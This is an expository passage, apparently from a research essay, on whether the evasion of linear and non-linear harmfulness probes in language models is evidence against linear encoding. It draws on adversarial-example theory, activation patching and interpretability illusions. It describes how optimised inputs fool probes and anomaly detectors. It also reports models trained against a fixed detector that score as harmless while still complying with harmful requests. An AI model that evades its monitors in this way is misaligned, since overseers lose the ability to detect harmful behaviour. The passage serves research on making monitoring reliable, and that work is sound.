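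*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either one role or one that dominates, and that the strongest activations matter most. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Weak activity therefore does little on ordinary text. But the damage in the interference sum comes from a hundred small contributions that normally cancel, and a study of ordinary text would find those harmless too. These studies were not designed to test whether such contributions remain harmless when someone makes them add up instead of cancelling.

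The new findings weaken the part of the account that rests on toy models, where features are independent by design and the network packs them together only because they rarely occur at the same time. If real networks mostly place related concepts near each other, as Cammarata argues, the overlaps that matter might be fewer and easier to predict than the toy models suggest. An attack on a harmfulness probe would then have to work through concepts related to harmfulness, which would probably affect the model's own reading as well. In that case, the toy results would be a poor guide to how easily a given probe fails.

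The worked example does not depend on any of this. It has one concept in 4,096 dimensions and no superposition. The probe fails because it was trained on a finite set of labelled activations and so points slightly away from u.

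## Whether a fooled probe can tell linear from non-linear encoding

A probe can be fooled even when the encoding is linear, but fooled probes could still be evidence against linear encoding. For example, a fair coin can land heads ten times in a row, but that result is strong evidence that the coin has two heads, because a two-headed coin always produces it and a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. A fooled probe is evidence against linear encoding only if probes are more likely to be fooled when the encoding is non-linear, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely.

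Linear probes detect harmfulness in ordinary requests, but this is compatible with both hypotheses. The model may store harmfulness along a direction, or in some other form that linear probes detect only through features that usually accompany harmfulness.

### A non-linear concept that is easy to misread

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a concept that is non-linear by construction. The task is to tell which of two spheres with the same centre a point came from. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and the main experiments use 500 dimensions. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere and to lie anywhere on it.

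No linear classifier can separate the two spheres. If the score w·x + b is above zero everywhere on the outer sphere, it is also above zero everywhere on the inner one, because each inner point lies on a straight line between two outer points and its score is a weighted average of theirs. A linear classifier that gets the whole outer sphere right therefore gets the whole inner sphere wrong. Allowing some errors on the outer sphere hardly helps, since the best linear classifier in 500 dimensions is right only about 53% of the time. Yet the concept is simple, because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one.

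Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then found errors by searching only along the sphere where each search started, so that the correct answer could not change. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

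They also proved a limit on how far away the errors can be. If a classifier is right on a fraction p of the inner sphere in n dimensions, with p at least one half and below 1, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, p = 0.99 gives a value of 2.33 and a distance of 0.10, while one error in ten million gives a value of 5.2 and a distance of 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore increases the distance by a factor of only about 2.2.

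The bound holds for any classifier because the proof uses only the share of the sphere on which the classifier is wrong. An older theorem in geometry shows that, for a given share, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap, the piece that a flat cut slices off a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the equator, far from most points. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the surface lies near the equator, at a typical height of 0.045, and a cap with 1% of it starts at about 0.10, close to most points.

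The researchers trained 60 networks to test the bound, in three designs and with up to 29 million parameters, and all of them came close to it. One design adds up squares, which is the right form for this task. After training on 50 million points, it was perfect. After training on one million, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along more than half of the 500 axes, and there were errors nearby. The encoding was the same in both cases, but the network trained on fewer points had learned the boundary less exactly.

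A probe of the right shape for a non-linear concept can fail in the same way as a linear probe for a linear concept. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of the bound for normally distributed noise. This version is a problem for the argument from fooled probes, because it implies that among classifiers with the same error rate in noise, the hardest to fool are those whose errors all lie beyond a flat boundary, as a linear classifier's do. In the image networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the nearest errors were mostly about as far away as they would be for a linear classifier with the same error rate.

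The bound is much looser for real data, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so geometry alone did not force them to be that close. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for small colour photographs, finding that the geometry of the data would allow a classifier to withstand small changes to more than 93% of the images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the spheres result as a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image recognition is impossible. The result is still an example of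 a vulnerable non-linear concept, but it does not establish how likely evasion is for harmfulness in a language model.

### Non-linear probes fail too

If linear probes failed because they could not follow a curved boundary for harmfulness, non-linear probes should hold up much better, but optimised inputs fool those too. The non-linear probes may have learned the wrong curves. But if a probe can fail by learning the wrong boundary, the failure of the linear probes is no longer a sign that linearity was the problem.

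*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes by changing the model instead of the input. The researchers trained models to lower a fixed detector's harmfulness score, to see whether the models would behave better. One detector was a single linear probe, and another combined 16 non-linear probes. Before training, both distinguished harmful from harmless text about equally well. Training moved both detectors' scores to the harmless side, but the models still complied with harmful requests.

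The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models and measured the chance that a random harmful example scored higher than a random harmless one. It had been 0.88 and 0.89 in the two original models, and was between 0.85 and 0.90 after training against the fixed detectors. The fixed linear detector failed because the activations for harmful and harmless text had shifted together across its threshold, though the two groups were still separable. Both detectors failed on a concept that a linear probe could read before and after training. This is direct evidence that a detector can fail while a linear encoding stays intact. Inputs that evade a detector may not work this way, because training can change a model in ways that an input cannot.

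Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, offer one reason why both linear and non-linear probes might fail. If ordinary data occupy only a few of the available dimensions, training determines a classifier's behaviour in those dimensions but leaves it more or less arbitrary in the others. A small step off the data can then cross the classifier's boundary, whether that boundary is flat or curved. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a proof. The argument is weaker for a linear probe whose weights start at zero, because ordinary training gives such a probe no weight in directions where the data never vary.

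### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that, before hearing about evasion, someone gives linear encoding a probability of 0.70. They think that optimised inputs would fool a fitted probe with probability 0.95 if the encoding is linear and 0.98 if it is not. Bayes' theorem gives the probability they should hold afterwards:

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.98) = 0.665 / 0.959 ≈ 0.69

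All three numbers are illustrative. The 0.95 is high because a probe fitted to a finite sample points slightly the wrong way, and below 1 because there might be no input that produces the required activation. The 0.98 is a little higher because a probe that detects harmfulness only through accompanying features has an extra way to fail.

The result depends mainly on the ratio of the two evasion probabilities. The table keeps the starting probability at 0.70 and varies them.

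| Probability of evasion if linear | Probability of evasion if not linear | Probability of linear encoding after evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Evasion is strong evidence against linear encoding only if it would be unlikely under a linear encoding. Someone who believes that a linear encoding guarantees a reliable probe would put the probability of evasion under a linear encoding at about 0.05, and would be right to lower their probability of linear encoding to 0.11. But that belief is premise 2 of the original argument, and there is little reason to hold it. If evasion has a probability of 0.95 under a linear encoding, raising its probability under a non-linear encoding to 1 makes almost no difference. For linear encoding to fall below even odds, evasion would have to be less than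 0.43 times as likely under a linear encoding as under a non-linear one.

Fooling more probes does not help much to distinguish linear from non-linear encoding either. Ten independent findings, each with a probability of 0.95 under linear encoding and 0.98 under non-linear encoding, would lower the probability of linear encoding from 0.70 to 0.63. But probes fitted to the same kind of ordinary text share the same weakness, so after one has failed, the next is almost certain to fail whether the encoding is linear or not.

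A probe that nobody could fool would be more informative. With the same numbers, that outcome has a probability of 0.05 if the encoding is linear and 0.02 if it is not, so observing it would raise the probability of linear encoding from 0.70 to 0.85. This result is fragile because it depends on the ratio of two small, guessed probabilities.

Some people will not want to choose a starting probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a family of views that say statisticians should ask only whether evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A likelihoodist would use only the ratio of 0.95 to 0.98, which is 0.97 and barely favours either hypothesis.

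### If non-linear probes were much harder to fool

Comparing probes could give better evidence than the failure of any one probe. Suppose researchers trained linear and non-linear probes on the same data, matched their accuracy on ordinary requests, and attacked both equally hard. If the non-linear probes were far harder to fool, that would be some evidence that the linear ones had been detecting the wrong thing.

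*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example in which a linear classifier's low robustness is correctly taken as a sign that a concept is not linearly encoded. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can get every image right, but only by measuring brightness. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can do so by detecting the line's orientation. With four pixels and a brightness offset of 0.05, a change of size 0.10 fools the best linear classifier, while the quadratic one withstands changes up to 0.71. Both have perfect ordinary accuracy, but the difference in robustness reflects the fact that orientation, the more conspicuous concept, is not linearly readable from the pixels.

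As an invented example, suppose that such a gap has a probability of 0.05 if the model encodes harmfulness linearly and 0.30 if it does not. Finding the gap would then lower the probability of linear encoding from 0.70 to 0.28. But the 0.05 is hard to defend, because a gap can arise in several ways when the encoding is linear.

One of them is capacity, meaning the range of functions that a classifier can compute. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructed a case in which the label is +1 or −1, and each of n coordinates independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and is otherwise its opposite. The sign of the coordinates' sum is a linear classifier that makes fewer than one error in a billion when n is 100,000. But each coordinate moves the sum toward the label by only 0.02 on average, so an attacker who can change every coordinate by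 0.5 easily reverses the sign. Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier is vulnerable here. A non-linear classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes the changes completely, so it is far more robust even though the label is linearly readable to almost any accuracy.

Training both probes on the same amount of data does not make the comparison fair either. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that learning to classify robustly can take far more examples than learning to classify accurately, whatever the type of model. A training set might be large enough to make one probe robust but too small for another, even if both are equally accurate on ordinary requests. In the spheres experiment, the network that added up squares made no test errors with either one million or 50 million training points, but only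 the larger set removed the errors near the test points.

A non-linear probe might also have a smoother boundary that stays farther from the data. Ford and colleagues found that training image networks on noisy or attacked images moved the nearest errors farther away, although the pixels encoded the images exactly as before. In Fawzi and colleagues' tests on handwritten 4s and 5s, fooling two non-linear classifiers with error rates of 0.6% and 0.5% took average changes of 0.24 and 0.32. Both classifiers received the same pixels, so the difference must come from the shapes of their boundaries. Fooling the linear classifier took a change of only 0.08, but its error rate was 7%, so the comparison was not at equal accuracy.

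Probes for language models add another complication because they have to combine scores from many tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests disguised with existing jailbreaks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 70% of the disguised requests. A non-linear probe that learned which tokens to weight missed 2%, but a linear probe that used the peak of a running average missed only 3%. This second linear probe raised many more false alarms than the first on some harmless inputs, such as multi-turn conversations about security, where it flagged 75% rather than 8%. Even so, most of the apparent advantage of non-linearity could come from how the probes combined their scores.

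If these alternatives raise the probability of a gap under linear encoding from 0.05 to 0.20, the same finding lowers the probability of linear encoding only from 0.70 to 0.61. Researchers could better estimate how likely a gap is under linear encoding by running the comparison on a concept they know is linear because they planted it along a chosen direction. If the non-linear probes outperformed the linear ones by as much on that concept, the gap would be weak evidence about how a model encodes harmfulness.

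It is not clear that linear probes are easier to fool than non-linear classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found linear probes about as robust as separate language models fine-tuned to detect harmful exchanges, when both were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. But the test used a fixed collection of jailbreaks, so it does not show how the two would compare if attackers optimised against each of them.

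## Natural activations and those produced by optimisation

A defender of the LRH can dismiss evading activations as artefacts, on the grounds that an optimiser made them and nothing like them occurs in normal use. A probe's failure on them would then not be evidence of how the model encodes harmfulness. This may be correct, but "artefact" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

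### Three meanings of "unnatural"

An activation can be unnatural because it is rare. Recipes in Faroese, for example, probably produce activations that a model almost never computes, but their rarity does not make them artefacts.

An activation can also lie outside the region that natural activations occupy. Natural data usually fill only a small part of the space available to them. If we colour the pixels of an image at random, for example, we almost always get static, because recognisable images form a very thin set within the space of all images. Researchers call such a set a manifold, and we can picture it as a surface. Points off the surface have zero probability of occurring in natural data, so ordinary testing would never include them.

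Finally, an activation can trigger computation in later layers that natural activations never trigger. Distance from the surface does not determine whether this happens, since an activation far from the surface may have no unusual effect on later layers and one close to it may have such an effect.

Whichever meaning applies, an evading activation is one that the model can reach, because some input produced it. Researchers often study models by overwriting activations directly, and an overwritten activation need not be reachable. Suppose a small network turns each input number x into the activation (x, 0, x). A researcher can write (3, 2, 1) into the network, but no input will ever produce it. Much of the evidence about unnatural activations comes from direct edits like this one, so it does not automatically apply to evading activations. (An attack that feeds the model vectors belonging to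 no token is closer to a direct edit than to an input.)

### On and off the surface of natural data

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images leave the surface on which natural images lie. That surface is unknown for real photographs, so they built a dataset for which it is known, using the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The letter, font and transformation settings completely determine each image, so the surface is the set of all images that these choices can produce.

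They first attacked classifiers in the usual way, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The point on the surface closest to each adversarial image was almost always the original image. The distance to the surface was therefore about the same as the size of the change, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle. They found the same pattern for handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

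Stutz and colleagues then searched along the surface by changing the settings instead of the pixels. This was much harder, but they found adversarial examples there too. For real images, they replaced the known settings with those of a learned image generator. Some of the changes they found are easy to describe, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

As the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000, the classifiers made fewer errors on test images, and attacks along the surface succeeded less often. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless the training included adversarial images. Stutz and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the surface are just generalisation errors, meaning images that could occur in natural data and that the classifier gets wrong.

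The distinction between natural and optimised activations matters for claims about the representations a model forms over natural inputs. An error a probe makes on the surface of natural activations is at least slight evidence against such a claim, but errors off that surface do not affect whether the claim is true, even if the probe misreads every activation there.

Evading activations may lie on the surface, even though adversarial images usually lie off it. A pixel attack can change each pixel independently, and Stutz and colleagues argue that leaving the surface is then the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier. An attacker who chooses tokens has less freedom, because the model's layers turn the tokens into activations, and many directions away from the surface may be out of reach. Classifiers can also make errors on the surface. In the experiment with two spheres, Gilmer and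 colleagues searched only along the spheres and still found errors close to typical points.

### Patterns that predict labels in natural data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) showed that many adversarial images are related to natural data. Calling an adversarial example an artefact also suggests, wrongly in these cases, that there is no such relationship.

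"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input x. If the label y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) over natural data is above zero, because the feature then tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst allowed change to every input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful predicts labels in natural data, but an opponent can reverse that relationship by changing the inputs.

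To find out whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They picked a new class for each image, changed the image very slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

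The new classifier did well on ordinary images, even though the visible content of its training images would have taught it the wrong answers. It must therefore have learned from the slight changes. This suggests that the attack had altered patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label in natural images, rather than meaningless quirks of the first classifier. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of these patterns are more interpretable than they look, because they are entangled with features that people do recognise.

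Ilyas and colleagues noted that Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples that do not work this way, and from which a new classifier learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call examples of this kind adversarial bugs. To identify them, they propose training several copies of a classifier from different random starting points and attacking one of them. If the altered image also changes the output of the other copies, it probably uses a pattern in the data that all of them learned. If the other copies are unaffected, the attack has exploited a flaw specific to the attacked copy's weights.

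A second check supports this division. Crawford and colleagues applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes from training to both kinds of adversarial image. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Images designed to fool only one copy kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Weak attacks tended to use bugs, while stronger ones mostly used predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and predictive patterns probably lie on a spectrum.

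An attack on a harmfulness probe could likewise exploit sampling noise in the probe's weights or a real pattern in its training data, such as bluntness if most of the harmful requests are blunt. To tell which, researchers could fit several probes to separate samples of requests and check whether an activation that evades the attacked probe also evades the others. If it evades only the attacked probe, the attack probably exploited noise. If it evades all of them, the probes may share a misleading correlate such as bluntness, or the input may have changed the model's own encoding of harmfulness.

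### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Whether it matters that an activation is off the surface depends on what later layers do with it. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied this question for direct edits. The most common edit is activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two inputs, copies all or part of an activation from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. Researchers use such edits to test whether a model uses a representation, and usually assume that the model could have computed the edited activation.

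A simple example shows why that assumption fails. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a circle of radius r, and take two points on its edge, (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies

√(r² + r²) = √2 · r

from the centre. The patched point is about 41% farther out than any natural activation, although each of its coordinates is perfectly ordinary. Grant and colleagues prove that if one copies coordinates between enough pairs of points, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes. They also tested three common kinds of edit on real models, and all three moved activations away from the natural distribution.

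Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, the null space of W is the set of vectors v for which Wv = 0. Adding any such vector to an activation h changes nothing in the result:

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

This holds for v of any length, so an activation can be far from the surface and still give exactly the same output. The idea extends from a matrix to all of a model's computation after a given layer. If we write that computation as ψ and the set of natural activations as X, the behavioural null space contains every v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X.

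Adding a vector in the null space of the model's later computation can still change a probe's score, because the probe is a separate readout with its own weights. The sideways shift in the worked example is such a vector. So an activation can diverge from natural ones in a way that is harmless to the model but makes a probe fail.

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning downstream computation that natural activations leave inactive. They give an example with three ReLU units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network adds the three outputs and chooses class A if the total is above zero, and class B otherwise. Either the first or the second unit is active on the natural activations of class A, and none of the three is active on those of class B.

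A researcher might try to change an activation from class B to class A by adding the average difference between the two classes. In the example, this works for both natural activations of class B. For one of them, however, the first two units stay at zero and the third outputs 0.5, so the network gives the expected answer only because of a unit that no natural activation in the example switches on. A researcher who took that answer as evidence of how the network normally recognises class A would be wrong about the mechanism.

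The effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example by adding a context value that can favour a third class, C. The same edited activation is assigned to class A at low context values and to class C at higher ones, including some values that would not move any natural activation to class C. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which is not feasible.

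They also stress that harm depends on what the researcher claims. A vector in the null space of W is harmless to claims about the layer's output, but it changes the individual products of weights and activations that the layer adds, so it could mislead someone studying those products.

### The interpretability illusion

Researchers knew of one such case before Grant and colleagues introduced the general distinction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change a model's answer as intended even if the model does not use that direction to encode the concept. They call this an interpretability illusion. It needs two directions at right angles to each other:

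1. Along the disconnected direction, activations differ between the two inputs, but nothing downstream depends on the difference.
2. Along the dormant direction, activations are the same for both inputs, but a change would affect the output.
3. The researcher patches along a direction halfway between these two. The activations differ along it, because of its disconnected part, so patching produces a shift.
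4. The shift moves the activation along both parts. The disconnected part has no effect, while the dormant part changes the output.

Patching along either part alone would do nothing, because the activations don't differ along the dormant direction and changing them along the disconnected direction has no effect.

The small network from earlier gives a numerical example. It turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and computes the output as 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the output always equals x. The first number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch from the run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction halfway between the first and second axes gives (3, 2, 1), and the output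 is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This result looks equally convincing, but the increase from 1 to 5 comes entirely from the second number, which is zero for every real input.

No input produces (1, 0, 5) either, so both patched activations are off the surface, which here is the line of points (x, 0, x). The misleading one is closer to the line, about 2.4 away compared with 2.8. Even in three dimensions, distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether an edit has used the normal mechanism.

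Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass on the position of the right name, and that one feed-forward layer between these heads contributes little. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired answer, on both that feed-forward layer and the residual stream, which carries the information. The table gives the average fall in the model's preference for the right name. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

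| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a disconnected component, meaning one that cannot affect the output by itself, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected component makes little difference. The feed-forward layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, which makes the illusion easy to produce. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

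Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, the method under criticism. Their best objection is that the test for the illusion also flags directions that are obviously fine. In the small network, the third axis carries the signal. But part of that axis lies in the null space of the output weights, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. If we remove that part and patch again from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify the network's real signal as an illusion. Wu and colleagues explain that natural activations vary in whatever directions earlier layers produce, and there is no reason for those directions to avoid the null spaces of later layers.

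They also question the evidence from real models. Patching the direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argued that a component that shifts half of the model's preference is still important, since three of them together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may have produced a direction that yields one particular answer rather than one that shows where the model stores facts.

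Wu and colleagues are right that a large component in the null space does not prove that a direction is illusory. The main danger, though, is still that an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. In the small network, the activation (3, 2, 1) gives the right answer through a number that real inputs never change, whatever we call this. The dispute is mostly about how often this happens in real models, which nobody could measure at the time because nobody knew which successful edits had worked for the wrong reason.

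### Planted hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this problem by adding hidden pathways to four real language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each planted unit responds to one direction in a later layer, and its threshold is slightly higher than any value the test prompts produce. The units are inactive on every test prompt, so the model behaves as before. But an edit can push the activation past the threshold, and the unit then shifts the answer one way or the other.

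Liu and Chen reran successful edits with the planted pathways switched off to see whether the edits had depended on them. If the answer changed back, the edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They tested about 1.4 million edits in 928 configurations, on two tasks. The model chooses between "is" and "are" to match a noun in one task, and between "he" and "she" for someone such as a king in the other.

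Liu and Chen first asked whether wrong-mechanism successes lie farther from natural activations than genuine ones. For each distance measure, they calculated the chance that a random wrong-mechanism success had a larger distance than a random genuine one, so a useless measure would score 0.5. Two standard measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat approximation of the surface nearby, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the gender task in all four models. The wrong-mechanism successes there were therefore usually closer to natural activations, as in the three-number example. Neither measure scored above 0.62 on any task. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the answer, while a genuine success often takes a larger one.

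Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later unit on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. They then repeated the edit while holding every unit within its range, and measured how much of the model's preference for the answer disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual units out of their normal ranges, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00. They also planted pathways that spread their effect over 128 existing neurons, each of which stayed within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. On these, the test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better for some models and tasks, but the problem remains open.

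Optimised edits very often used the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, 81–100% of its successes went mainly through those pathways. When they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, it still succeeded on 8–26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways. On GPT-2, they largely corrected unrestricted DAS by penalising unusual activity in later layers, which reduced the share of its successes that went through the pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

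Such cases were much rarer in unmodified models. For standard edits, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes depended on units outside their normal ranges. In Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes did, even when DAS could not use the main directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when DAS had to avoid one or four of the main directions, about 30% of its successes on the noun task and 12–14% on the gender task depended on units outside their normal ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm which mechanism produced the answer.

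Unmodified models could still have many hidden pathways despite the low rates, because the check can miss them. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual units left their ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. The results do show that an optimiser will often use a convenient hidden pathway if one exists, and that in most unmodified models it rarely had to push individual units out of range to succeed.

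### What the optimiser is rewarded for

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general explanation of why learned edits can mislead. Methods such as DAS often find a part of an activation that changes the output more than the whole activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of this extra effect comes from the training objective, though people have taken it as a sign that the part isolates the concept especially well.

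Let Δ be the difference between the activations on two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, copying the whole activation from one input to the other changes the output by w·Δ, and copying only the part along a unit vector d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). If we split the activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of copying each part add up to the effect of copying the whole. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole only if the other parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

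If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole activation changes the output by 1, and so does copying along Δ. Copying along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by about 1.21, because this leaves out a part whose effect is −0.21. The larger change includes movement along the second coordinate, which the inputs did not change, so it doesn't mean that the direction captures the concept better.

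If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying only the component along the direction halfway between w and Δ still has an effect of 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion; here the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. An objective that always rewards a larger effect will select such a direction wherever one exists.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 models. Copying the whole activation just before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with its usual objective had a larger effect than that on almost all tasks, and in one example about film reviews its effect was three times as large. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of copying the whole activation instead of producing the largest possible effect.

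The same caution applies to optimised inputs, although they change activations only indirectly. Optimising an input to lower a probe's score selects for any change that lowers it, so a large fall does not show that the harmfulness has gone.

### Are evading activations unnatural?

Optimised inputs are rare, since hardly anyone would write one by accident. Their activations need not be rare at the layer the probe reads, because different inputs can produce nearly the same activation. Even a rare activation may lie on the surface that natural activations occupy, in which case the probe's error is an ordinary generalisation error.

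Bailey and colleagues found that detectors of unusual activations also miss the evading ones. This is a more direct problem for the claim that evading activations lie off the natural distribution, because such detectors should catch activations that are plainly unlike natural ones.

But their failure doesn't prove that the activations are natural, because a detector registers only the kind of unusualness it measures. In the circle example, a detector that checks each coordinate separately would accept the point (r, r), while one that measures distance from the centre would reject it. If an attacker has optimised an input against a detector, the input's activation will look normal by that detector's measure, even if it is unusual in other ways.

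Anyone who claims that evading activations are off the natural distribution has to show it with a measure that played no part in the optimisation. The comparison should include natural but unusual requests, such as those in rare languages or strange formats. If evading activations are no farther from typical activations than the activations from these unusual requests are, the claim has little support.

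Distance from natural activations can be misleading, so showing that an evading activation uses a hidden pathway would take a different test. Researchers could adapt Liu and Chen's method by running the model on an evading input while holding later units within their ranges on ordinary requests. If the model no longer carried out the request, that would be some evidence that it had relied on unusual computation, though not conclusive evidence, because later layers can compensate when researchers interfere with earlier ones. If the model still carried out the request, a hidden pathway would be less likely, but one that works through an unusual combination of normal values could have escaped the test.

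A defender of the LRH may not need any of these results. Rare errors don't refute the claim that a model linearly represents harmfulness over ordinary requests, whether or not the activations are on the surface. But calling the activations artefacts is no defence of the claim that one probe works on every input, because the model does compute them when someone supplies the input.

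## How linear probes fare on inputs nobody optimised

Probe failures on ordinary inputs are a bigger problem for the LRH than failures on optimised inputs, because claims of linear encoding are almost always about ordinary inputs. Rare attacks barely change a probe's error rate. But if a probe always misclassifies a style used in 2% of ordinary requests, its accuracy on ordinary requests is at most 98%, so it can't support a claim of 99%.

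Failures on ordinary inputs are also harder to attribute to a slight misalignment of the probe. In the worked example, the misalignment mattered only because an attacker could search for the one shift that exploited it. Nobody runs that search when a user makes a typo or asks a question late in a long conversation, so if the probe fails badly on these inputs, they probably differ from its training data in some systematic way.

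One probe's failure doesn't refute the claim that some linear probe works. The probe may have learned the wrong thing, or the model may encode the concept differently in the new context. To find out which, researchers have to train new probes.

| What happens with new probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One linear probe reads both the old and the new inputs | The original probe learned the wrong thing |
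| Separate linear probes read the old and the new inputs, but no single one reads both | The direction changes with context |
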